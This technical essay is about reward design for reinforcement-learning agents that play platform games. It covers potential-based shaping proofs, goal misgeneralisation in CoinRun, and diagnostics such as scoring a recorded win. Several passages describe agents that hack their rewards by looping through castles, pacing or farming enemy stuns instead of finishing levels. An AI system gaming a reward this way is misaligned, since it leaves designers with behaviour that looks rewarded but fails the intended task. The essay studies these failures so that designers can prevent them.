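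Mario can't get through World 8-4 by running right, whichever path he takes. Thonky's *World 8-4*, a guide for players, explains that he has to go down a particular pipe with a Piranha Plant in it, or the game returns him to an earlier part of the castle. The game checks his height as it does in World 4-4, but here the required height is one at which he can't stand, so running past the pipe always sends him back. The reward includes nothing for entering the pipe.

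plangym, a software library built on top of the same package, has its own Mario reward, which handles one of these jumps. It adds 25,000 times the world number and 5,000 times the stage number to x. When Mario enters a new stage and his x falls back to the start, the stage number more than makes up for it. A loop inside a castle changes neither number, so plangym's value still falls by 1,024 there. The library also adds 10 while Mario is in a pipe. That would help with the pipe he needs in World 8-4, but he gets the same 10 for the trap pipe nearby, which Thonky warns leads back to the first pipe.

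### When the reward is right and the agent pursues something else

An agent that runs right on a level where it shouldn't may still have a good reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward specifies.

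The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, they moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

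In training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" had led to the same behaviour, and the agent seems to have learned the second, which was probably easier. The coin still had some effect, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment with 100,000 training levels, also reports a small advantage of 3.63% for the standard agent, but suggests that a trained agent may simply be better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

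The position reward for Mario and the CoinRun agent both mistakenly equate moving right with progress. A designer wrote this mistake into Mario's reward, while the CoinRun agent learned it from the training levels, even though it was rewarded only for the coin. The CoinRun reward was also correct on the test levels, where the agent got 10 for touching the coin wherever it was and 0 for reaching the wall without it.

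Varying the coin's position during training can help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. A little variety is not always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

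In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalised this as a theorem. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, which leads to similar behaviour on most training levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. CoinRun levels with the coin at the far end are non-distinguishing, and those with the coin partway through are usually distinguishing.

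In practice, training stops at a nearly optimal policy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training ends within 0.02 of the best possible average. If at most 2% of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that ignores the coin can lose at most 0.02 on average, so training may end with that policy. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. A learning algorithm may still find the better policy, so Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% random coins is compatible with the theorem.

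As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent changes its behavior. They prove that a policy within a small margin of the best possible under this method is within the same margin of optimal on any mix of levels from the same space. In their experiments, existing algorithms of this type were more robust than ordinary training, but they sometimes failed too.

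The proof assumes a reliable reward for the true goal on the distinguishing levels. A memory variable that has stopped measuring progress breaks this assumption. In World 4-4, the Mario reward is higher for running in circles than for beating the boss, so an agent that beats the boss incurs regret. Adding that castle to the training set would give the agent more practice at looping, and an adversary that picks levels by regret would make the problem worse.

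Abdel Sadek and colleagues' classification is still useful for memory rewards if the memory reward is the proxy and finishing the level is the true goal. The classification is narrower than the definition at the start of this section because it considers only optimal policies. Without discounting, Labyrinth Zone, Act 2 would count as non-distinguishing, since the best way to maximise horizontal position is to finish the level, but a learning agent would still lose reward throughout the detour.

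### Exploits on the training level, and rewards the agent never reaches

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking, a broader term, as performing well on a proxy reward and poorly on the true one. It also cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, under which a proxy is hackable if it gives some policy a higher value than another policy that is better under the true reward.

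By this definition, an agent that loops through World 4-4 is hacking its reward. The change of level caused that problem, since the same reward has no such loop on an ordinary stage. But often the exploit exists on the training level itself, as with the agent that paced back and forth in front of the flag in the corridor. *cis730 presentation*, a student project on Mario Bros., an earlier game than Super Mario Bros., describes another example. The aim was to complete the first level, and the reward was the game's score. Mario earns 10 points for stunning an enemy by hitting the platform under it, and must then run into the enemy to defeat it. If he doesn't, the enemy recovers after about nine seconds and he can stun it again for another 10 points. The presentation warns that an agent may get stuck repeating this, but doesn't report an agent doing so.

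The loop in this example occurs without any change to the level, so the designer could have found it by studying level 1. The designer could not find a variable that stops measuring progress in a different level this way, because the reward works correctly in level 1.

In an exploration failure, the reward is right, but the agent never does enough to earn it. This was kaihe's explanation for the second failure on level 2 of Contra. It can look just like a broken reward, because the agent's total reward stays low and its behaviour does not improve.

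### Scoring a recorded win

A developer can tell these cases apart before training by computing the reward on a recording of someone beating the level, which requires only a few minutes of play.

First, the developer plays the new level to the end and saves the memory variables at every step. Saving only the button presses is risky if the environment is partly random. The Sonic benchmark, for example, delays each action by one frame with a probability of 0.25, so the same presses can lead to a different run. Then the developer runs the unchanged reward code over the recording and over at least one failed run on the same level, such as standing still, dying early or running right until something blocks the way. If an agent has already trained, the developer should include its runs too.

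| Cause | Reward for the recorded win | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Variable has stopped measuring progress | Normal on the old level. On the new one, no higher than for a failed run, or flat or falling for long stretches | Gets stuck, or earns reward without advancing |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Clearly higher than for a failed run on both levels | Plays skilfully on the new level but earns little |
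| Reward hacking on the training level | Lower than for the agent's own losing run on that level | Earns a lot without winning |
| Exploration failure | Clearly higher than for a failed run, with rewards along the way | Almost never earns those rewards |

In CoinRun, a player who touches the coin gets 10 and the agent that runs past it to the wall gets 0. The reward ranks the two runs correctly, so the policy is at fault. The reward is at fault in World 4-4, where an agent that runs five laps earns more than a player who beats the boss.

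The comparison has to use the same discount factor as training and start from more than one point. In Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, a winning run has a higher undiscounted total than a run that stops at the first turning point. But with a discount factor of 0.99, counting from the turning point, stopping scores higher than winning if the detour is long enough. A plot of the accumulated reward over time would show where this happens as a long dip in the curve.

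Shaping terms also need to be scored separately from the task reward. A bonus of 100 for winning, like the one in kaihe's first reward, ranks nearly any win above nearly any failure, even if the other terms no longer have anything to do with the level. On level 2 of Contra, scoring the distance term by itself would have exposed the problem.

It helps to have a person try the level using only the agent's buttons. If they can't finish it, the set of actions needs fixing before the reward or exploration. This check would have shown whether the missing up button was an obstacle in kaihe's project.

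The test's result depends on which failed runs it includes. Someone who falls into the lava on one run of World 4-4 and beats the boss on the next will find that the win earns more, and may conclude that the reward is sound. The test reveals the loop only if one of the failed runs takes the wrong path several times. A recorded win also covers only one route, and another route to the same exit may earn much less. A single losing run that earns more than a win shows that the reward is wrong, but even if a hundred losing runs earn less, a trained agent might still find one that earns more.

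## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

No number of recorded runs can prove that a shaping term is safe, but for potential-based terms there is a proof. The potential function Φ is usually the designer's guess at how promising each state is. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Policy invariance is the guarantee that the set of optimal policies stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves this for any Φ, including a bad guess, although a bad guess can slow down learning.

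### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. The return from the shaping rewards alone is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁. On the next move it loses Φ(s₁), which discounting reduces to γΦ(s₁), so the gain and the loss cancel. The same happens in every state between the first and the last, and only two terms remain:

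γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the start and finish, not on the path between them.

In an endless run with γ below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero if Φ is bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed limits. A potential equal to a two-byte memory variable is always bounded, since two bytes can't hold more than 65,535. With γ at 0.99, even that maximum adds only about 0.0001 to the return after 2,000 steps.

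Shaping therefore adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy that starts in s₀, so it can't change which policy has the highest return.

### A corridor with four squares

Take a corridor with squares 0 to 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The character starts on square 0. Reaching the flag on square 3 earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer sets Φ to 2, 4 and 6 on squares 0, 1 and 2, and to 0 on the flag, because the potential has to be zero where an episode ends. The moves then earn these shaping rewards:

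| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 |
| 2 to flag | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |
| 1 back to 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 |

A character that walks straight to the flag collects 1.6 + 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.81 × (−6) = −2 in shaping rewards, which is −Φ(0). If the character instead steps to square 1, returns to square 0 and then walks to the flag, the detour earns 1.6 − 0.9 × 2.2 = −0.38. The rest of the walk, which starts two moves later, earns 0.81 × (−2) = −1.62, so the total is again −2.

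| Run | Task return | Shaping return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the flag | 8.10 | −2 | 6.10 |
| One detour, then the flag | 6.56 | −2 | 4.56 |
| Back and forth between 0 and 1 forever | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The detour lowers the character's return by 1.54 with or without shaping, because it delays the flag by two moves. A plain bonus for moving right has no matching penalty for moving back. A simulated bicycle in a well-known experiment rode in circles because its reward had the same flaw.

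A common explanation of the theorem is that a loop earns no shaping reward. *Shaping*, a university lecture (Parr, 2024), gives this explanation for the case without discounting, where it is exact. With discounting, a loop of n moves that returns to s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is a loss if Φ(s) is positive, as in the detour above, and a gain if Φ(s) is negative.

Negative potentials are common because a natural choice for Φ is minus the distance to the goal. If Φ is −6, −4 and −2 on the first three squares and 0 on the flag, stepping from square 0 to square 1 and back earns 1.14 each time. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of moves that returns to its starting state and earns net shaping reward each time round. It is harmless here because looping forever earns 6 in total, the same as walking straight to the flag, and walking to the flag also earns the task reward. A positive reward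 cycle in a discounted potential-based term is therefore not necessarily a bug.

### The same proof in terms of action values

Many learning algorithms work with action values. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over chance and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves the theorem by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

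Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This has the same form as the original equation, with r + F in place of r and Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. So Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal action value under the shaped reward. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action doesn't change.

On square 1 of the corridor with the positive potentials, moving right is worth 9 and moving left is worth 7.29. With shaping, the values are 5 and 3.29. Both are lower by Φ(1) = 4, so moving right is still worth 1.71 more.

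The shift by −Φ(s) applies to the values of every policy, not only the optimal one. If a policy falls 0.5 short of the optimum under the task reward, it also falls 0.5 short under the shaped reward. This matters because training usually ends with a policy that is good but not optimal.

The equation also shows what an ideal potential would be. If Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, which is 8.1, 9 and 10 on the first three squares, every move to the right earns a combined reward of exactly 0. Moving left from square 1 earns −1.71, which is the full loss in return from that mistake. Because the agent receives this penalty immediately, it can choose correctly by comparing only the next rewards. A designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, but they are a reasonable target when guessing a potential.

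*Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives two such guesses for grid worlds. On a plain grid where each move has a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, Φ is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. On a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, Φ is −(4.5 − n)t/5, where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. Φ can depend only on the state, so this works only because the state includes the flags collected as well as the agent's position.

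### What holds for every other term

The theorem has a converse. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an added reward term that no potential function can produce may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended both directions of the theorem to games with several players, and their wording of the converse shows what "may" means. If a term is not potential-based, there may exist a transition function and a task reward for which the players' equilibrium changes. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, so on a game level it describes the layout and the rules. With one player, an equilibrium is an optimal policy. The converse therefore means that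 for every term that is not potential-based, there is at least one combination of transitions and task reward in which the policy that is optimal with the term added is wrong for the original task.

For example, suppose two passages lead from the same start to the same exit in the same number of moves, and a shaping term adds 1 for entering the upper passage and nothing anywhere else. No potential function can produce this term, because the total shaping reward from a potential function depends only on the start, the exit and the number of moves, which are the same for both passages. If the task reward is 0.5 for entering the lower passage, that passage is better by 0.5 under the task reward alone, but the upper one is better by 0.5 once the shaping term is added.

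The same term does no harm if the lower passage gives a task reward of 2, or if a wall blocks the upper passage. The converse guarantees that a bad case exists, but the designer's own level may not be one.

The original version of the converse assumes that nothing is known about the transitions, so the bad case could be an absurd world in which a character can jump from any square to any other. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based terms with a bounded Φ are still the only safe ones under much weaker assumptions. Roughly, it is enough that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent can choose between them in some of the environments. One of their examples is a designer who knows that the environment is a grid but not where the walls are.

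Someone who writes a reward for a game without seeing all of its levels is in nearly this position. The character moves in small steps on every level, and only the layout is unknown. However, the proof by Jenner and colleagues allows any task reward, while a game designer usually has a fixed one, such as finishing the level. A term could therefore be safe for that task on every level of a particular game without being potential-based.

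The bonus for moving right shows how the same term can be harmless on one level and harmful on another. In the earlier six-square corridor, with a flag worth 1 and γ at 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 was harmless. Now put the flag at the left end and start the character at the right end:

- If the flag is five squares away, walking to it is worth about 0.66 and pacing forever about 0.47, the same as before, so the agent still does best by going to the flag.
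- If the flag is ten squares away, walking to it is worth only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the agent does better by pacing.

The bonus rewards movement in the wrong direction in both corridors, but it changes the optimal policy only in the longer one. An ad hoc term that succeeds on level 1 may still fail on level 2, but the theorem doesn't show that it will, so someone has to work out what the term does there. A potential-based term needs no such check because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in all these corridors, even if Φ rises towards the wrong end.

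### The conditions

The cancellation depends on three conditions, and all of them are easy to break in code.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Parr remarks that people sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping term and reward only the change in Φ, which is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the four-square corridor, suppose that the flag is worth 5 instead of 10 and that the character can also stand still. With the undiscounted term, waiting on square 2 earns 0, while touching the flag earns 5 − 6 = −1. An agent that learns with γ = 0.9 then does best by stopping one square before the flag.

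With the correct term, waiting on square 2 earns 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6 per step, or −6 in total, so touching the flag for −1 is better. The undiscounted term adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) per move, which is a small reward for being in a state with high potential. A developer who adjusts γ therefore has to change it in both the shaping term and the learning algorithm.

The potential also has to be zero wherever an episode ends. In an endless run, γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears, but an episode that stops after T steps keeps it, and the agent's choices affect which state comes last. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states:

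| | Final state 1 | Final state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1,000 | 10 |
| Combined reward with γ = 0.9 | 900 | 109 |
| Combined reward if both potentials are zero | 0 | 100 |

The agent chooses between them from a state with a potential of 0. It should go to state 2, but with these potentials it prefers state 1 for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last move, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same imbalance can occur between the states just before the end. Setting the final potential to zero works because the last move then subtracts the potential the agent has built up on the way.

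In a game, the potential must be 0 at every kind of ending, including death and a time limit. Any state can be the last one when time runs out, so the code has to replace Φ(s′) with 0 whenever an episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes. Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode.

With the negative potentials from the corridor, a character that dies on square 0 receives a shaping reward of 0 − (−6) = 6 at that moment. A character that survives collects the same 6 in shaping rewards over the rest of its run, so the shaping does not favor dying.

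Finally, the derivation assumes that Φ is fixed. If a state's potential changes between the agent's arrival and departure, the gain and the loss no longer match unless the code handles the change correctly, as described below.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that a potential-based term has the same effect as a better starting point. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

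Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Wiewiora compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each table entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

One move in the four-square corridor shows why. Suppose α is 0.5, the potentials are 2, 4 and 6, and both agents step from square 0 to square 1. The shaped agent starts with all its estimates at zero and receives a shaping reward of 1.6, so its estimate for this move rises by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The other agent starts with estimates of 2 for this move and 4 for both moves from square 1, so its estimate for this move rises by 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 − 2), which is also 0.8. The two agents' estimates for the move still differ by Φ(0) = 2. By induction, the same is true after any number of moves.

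Since the gap is the same for all actions in a state, the two agents also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between action values. Wiewiora notes that nearly all policies in use have this property. It holds for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value and for one that sometimes acts at random instead.

The equivalence helps explain the theorem, because a starting guess affects where the agent looks first, but enough experience eventually corrects it. The equivalence also explains why the final potential has to be zero. No action follows the end of an episode, so the value there needs no guess and is known to be 0.

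Wiewiora recommends setting a small table's starting values directly and leaving the reward unchanged. This is harder for an agent that learns from screen images with a neural network, because it has no table to fill. The proof covers Q-learning and algorithms that learn values in the same way, but not PPO, which kaihe's project and the Sonic baselines use. Policy invariance still applies to PPO, because it depends on the reward and the environment, not on the learning algorithm.

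### Potentials for actions

A designer can't directly recommend an action, such as jumping at the edge of a pit, with a potential that depends only on the state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action.

Each action value now falls by its own potential, Φ(s, a), so the ranking of the actions can change. On square 1 of the corridor, moving right is worth 9 and moving left 7.29. If the designer recommends moving right by giving it a potential of 3 and moving left a potential of 0, the shaped values are 6 and 7.29. An agent that picks the higher value goes left, despite the designer's good advice. To choose correctly, it has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing the actions.

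### Potentials that change during training

Some methods learn the potential while the agent is training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this preserves the optimal policies if the code uses each state's potential as it was when the agent visited that state. The shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′.

Suppose the agent arrives on square 1 when the square's potential is 4, and the potential rises to 10 before the agent leaves. The next shaping reward has to subtract 4 to cancel what the agent gained on arrival. A program that looks up the potential again would subtract 10, which is 6 too much, so the program has to store the old value.

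The guarantee holds even if the potential never converges. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing throughout training. They also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold when the potential changes, because starting values can't reflect later changes. The shaped agent may therefore explore differently from one that starts with the initial potentials in its table, even though both have the same optimal policies.

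It is less clear how fast a potential can change before it disturbs learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods with changing rewards and describes the relationship between the speed of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

### Arbitrary advice, and an error in the proof

It would be convenient to take any reward a designer thinks of and convert it into a potential-based one. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to do this. Their agent learns a second set of action values, Φ, from the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies, on average,

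Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranged, this is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice, so the potential-based term reproduces the designer's reward on average.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and advice that rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time, because it found a loop of moves that earned positive reward and stopped heading for the goal. With the new method, the same advice made learning much faster than no advice. They also note that the potential x + y, where x and y are the agent's coordinates, does better at the beginning, because the agent doesn't have to learn it first.

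Because this potential depends on actions and changes during training, the agent has to add it back to its shaped values before choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent should add the initial potential, Φ₀. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, the agent can act on its shaped values as they are.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is wrong. The shift at time t is the current potential, Φₜ, which equals Φ₀ only at the first step, so starting from zero doesn't protect the optimal policy. The earlier experiments couldn't have revealed the error because they used only good advice.

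Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with bad advice on a grid of four squares, where the agent earned extra reward for moving away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent failed to settle on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. When they added the current potential back, the agent found the optimal policy. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without any advice. Positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero, so adding the current potential back penalizes the actions the advice recommends.

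Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary action values from the task reward only and, separately, learns Φ from the advice as before. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. From then on, the agent learns as it would without advice, which is why the advice can't change the final policy if training continues long enough.

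In the tests by Behboudian and colleagues, PIES found the optimal policy on the four-square grid despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both on the 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. But they tuned C to the quality of the advice. On the four-square grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a developer who doesn't yet know whether the advice is good would have to guess C.

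These tasks are also far smaller than a console game. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* argues that PIES is effectively unsuitable for complex environments and proposes another action-dependent method. The paper mainly addresses intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards for exploring, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. These rewards are hard to express as a potential because they often come from a model that is still learning and depend on more than the current state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) had already extended potential-based shaping to such rewards and proved that their version preserves the optimal policies.

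## Which common game rewards are potential-based

Most rewards read from game memory are based on the change in a variable. A potential-based term is also based on a change, in this case of the potential, so the two often look alike in code. They differ when the variable falls, when it stays the same and when the episode ends.

### Adding up a loop

Without discounting, a potential-based term sums to zero around any closed loop. If the agent can get from any state to any other, a term that sums to zero around every closed loop is also potential-based. Its potential Φ at each state is the sum of the term along any route there from a fixed starting state. Every route gives the same sum because all loops sum to zero.

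To test a shaping reward, a designer therefore looks for sequences of moves that return the game to the same situation and adds up the shaping reward along the way. If the total is positive, the agent can repeat the loop to collect more reward. If it is negative, the agent is penalized for a detour that leaves it no worse off, which matters when the level requires that detour.

With discounting, even a correct shaping term has loops that don't sum to zero, as the four-square corridor showed. Jenner and colleagues instead check whether two routes with the same start, end and number of moves earn the same return. In their version of calculus, the shaping reward is the gradient of the potential, and the return is a line integral, which adds up the gradient along a route.

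The smallest comparison of this kind is between two routes of two moves each, with the same start and end states. Jenner and colleagues call this pair of routes a diamond. The curl is the difference between the two routes' returns. They prove that a term is potential-based if it has zero curl on every diamond, provided that any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state.

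A single diamond, meaning two paths of equal length between the same two states, is enough to test most game rewards. Suppose a term gives 1 for a step to the right and 0 for waiting, with γ = 0.99. Stepping right and then waiting gives a discounted total of 1, while waiting and then stepping right gives 0.99. The difference, or curl, is 0.01, so the term is not potential-based. A potential-based term subtracts (1 − γ)Φ(s) for each step spent standing still, so a term that always gives 0 for waiting can be potential-based only if its potential is zero everywhere.

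When γ is below 1, the usual rewards for a change in a game value are not exactly potential-based. For some, the difference is so small that it rarely matters. For others, it is large enough that losing gives the agent more reward than winning.

### Three ways to pay for position

Consider a character that moves from position 0 to 3, back to 0, to 3 again and on to 6. Three common rewards give it different amounts:

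| Move | Signed change | Forward-only change | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 to 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The signed change is the raw Sonic reward. With Φ as the position, it splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based. The rest is a small reward at each step for being far to the right, like the per-step reward that leaving out the discount caused in the four-square corridor. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these rewards is an average of the agent's future positions, weighted most heavily toward the near future. The signed change therefore rewards the agent for this average minus its current position.

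This explains why standing still had a higher return than the detour in Labyrinth Zone. If the turning point is at position 1,000 and the designer uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, going 150 steps left and 150 steps back has a return of −951, the same as standing still for 300 steps.

A developer reading the training log may well mistake the correct version for a bug, because the agent can lose reward while running the right way. At position 1,000, waiting earns −10 and a step to the right earns −9.01. Moving right is still better by 0.99, but its reward is positive only below position 99.

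An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the signed change's contribution to the returns of two policies with the same start can differ by at most the range of Φ. If the task reward separates good policies from bad ones by more than that, the signed change can't reverse their order. In Contra, 0.1 per pixel over the 3,072 pixels to the boss gives a range of about 307, three times kaihe's bonus of 100 for winning. The distance term could therefore outweigh the win, but on level 1 both reward going right.

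#### Paying only for forward movement

The clamp in kaihe's distance term sets negative changes to zero, so the term is a forward-only reward. Gym Retro produces the same kind of term whenever a scenario file gives a variable a `reward` coefficient but no `penalty`, as in the two-line Contra example.

Wherever the variable can fall again, the agent can step back for free and get paid for the same ground once more. With kaihe's numbers, each forward step of at least 3 pixels pays 0.3, so pacing pays 0.3 every two steps. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is

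0.3 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 15.1

A win bonus of 100 is worth less than pacing if the win is more than 188 steps away, or about 12.5 seconds of play. The idle penalty helps a little, because a pacing agent never passes its furthest point. After 20 steps it loses 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of about 4.1. That reduces the value of pacing to 11.0 and moves the break-even point to 219 steps. The penalty of 50 for reaching 4,000 steps has almost no effect at this discount factor until the last few hundred steps.

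Running forward at full speed earns a reward of 0.3 per step, twice as much as pacing, so an agent with open ground ahead has no reason to pace. Pacing becomes attractive when the way forward is blocked or the next stretch is likely to kill the character, which is also when a designer most wants the agent to keep trying.

If d is the change in position, a forward-only reward is max(d, 0) = d/2 + |d|/2. The first term is half the signed change, and the second rewards movement in either direction. Without discounting, an agent can farm only the second term. Jenner and colleagues prove that, on a finite set of states with given weights for the moves, every reward splits in exactly one way into a potential-based part and a remainder with zero divergence, meaning that as much reward flows into each state as out of it. If the agent can reverse every move, and both directions have equal weight,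 this remainder is exactly |d|/2.

However, the cycle does not exist on level 1 of Contra. Tomorrow Corporation explains that each screen has a list of enemies sorted by scroll distance, and that the game needs to check only the next entry because the screen scrolls in one direction. *Contra analysis*, a reprint of Allan Blomquist's articles for Tomorrow Corporation, adds that no level supports moving backwards. The scroll position therefore never falls during the level, so the lower limit of kaihe's clamp has no effect.

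The baseline's test results are consistent with this. Crossing 3,072 pixels once at full speed earns at least 230.4 points, and the agent that reached the boss earned 234.9. At most 4.5 points could therefore have come from rewards for covering the same ground again, whereas a hundred steps of pacing would have added 15.

So the level prevented the exploit, and the same formula would be unsafe in Sonic, where the character can run left at any time. It would also be unsafe on level 1 of Contra with a different variable. Tomorrow Corporation points out that Contra stores the player's position relative to the screen, so this value is 0 at the left edge wherever the camera is. Data Crystal lists it at `$334`. A developer might reasonably choose this address because it holds the character's own position, but the character can walk back and forth across the visible screen, and a forward-only reward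 on that byte would reward every move to the right.

The upper end of the clamp can also let an agent gain reward by moving in a cycle, even when moving back gives negative reward. Suppose the variable can fall and a signed reward caps each change at 3 pixels in either direction. An agent that goes forward 12 pixels in four steps of 3 gains 12, but if it returns in three steps of 4, it loses only 9. With any cap that sometimes applies, the total reward no longer depends only on the change in position, as happened with the clip in Mario's looping castle.

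#### Paying for new records

The Sonic learning algorithms trained on a reward for getting further right than before. This reward is a difference in potential if the state includes the record m, the furthest right the character has been, as well as the character's position. With Φ equal to m, the reward is m′ − m, which again differs from the exact potential-based form only by a small extra reward of (1 − γ)m′ per step.

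The record can't fall, so the agent can't earn extra reward by turning back and covering the same ground again. The total reward for an episode is at most the length of the level, or 9,000 on the benchmark's scale. Nichol and colleagues report that training on new records instead of the raw reward substantially improved Rainbow, an algorithm that learns action values from screen images.

An agent that sees only the screen has no access to the record. It gets a reward for a stretch of corridor on the first visit but not on the second, even though the two images may be identical. The agent then has to learn one value for both situations, which may slow learning. Including the record in the observation would remove the ambiguity.

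Enlarging the state can also make a bad reward look safe. If the state includes the total reward so far, any reward can be written as a change in that total. Policy invariance would still fail, because a potential-based term must subtract the whole total when the episode ends. The running maximum is reasonably safe because the level's length limits it. A designer should therefore repeat a loop many times in the game itself and check whether the rewards stop.

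### Score and kills

The game's score almost never falls, so a reward for any rise in the score is also a difference in potential, provided the state is enlarged to include the score. But the rewards stop only if the game runs out of ways to score.

On level 1 of Contra, soldiers keep running in from the edges of the screen even if the player stands still. *Contra analysis* describes a timer that gives the game a chance to create a soldier each time it reaches zero. The timer runs at three quarters of its normal rate while the screen is scrolling, so standing still brings a third more chances per second than scrolling does. After 30 of these soldiers on one screen, the game drops some protections for new players but keeps creating more soldiers. On some screens, including the first screen of every level, the game blocks all or most of them.

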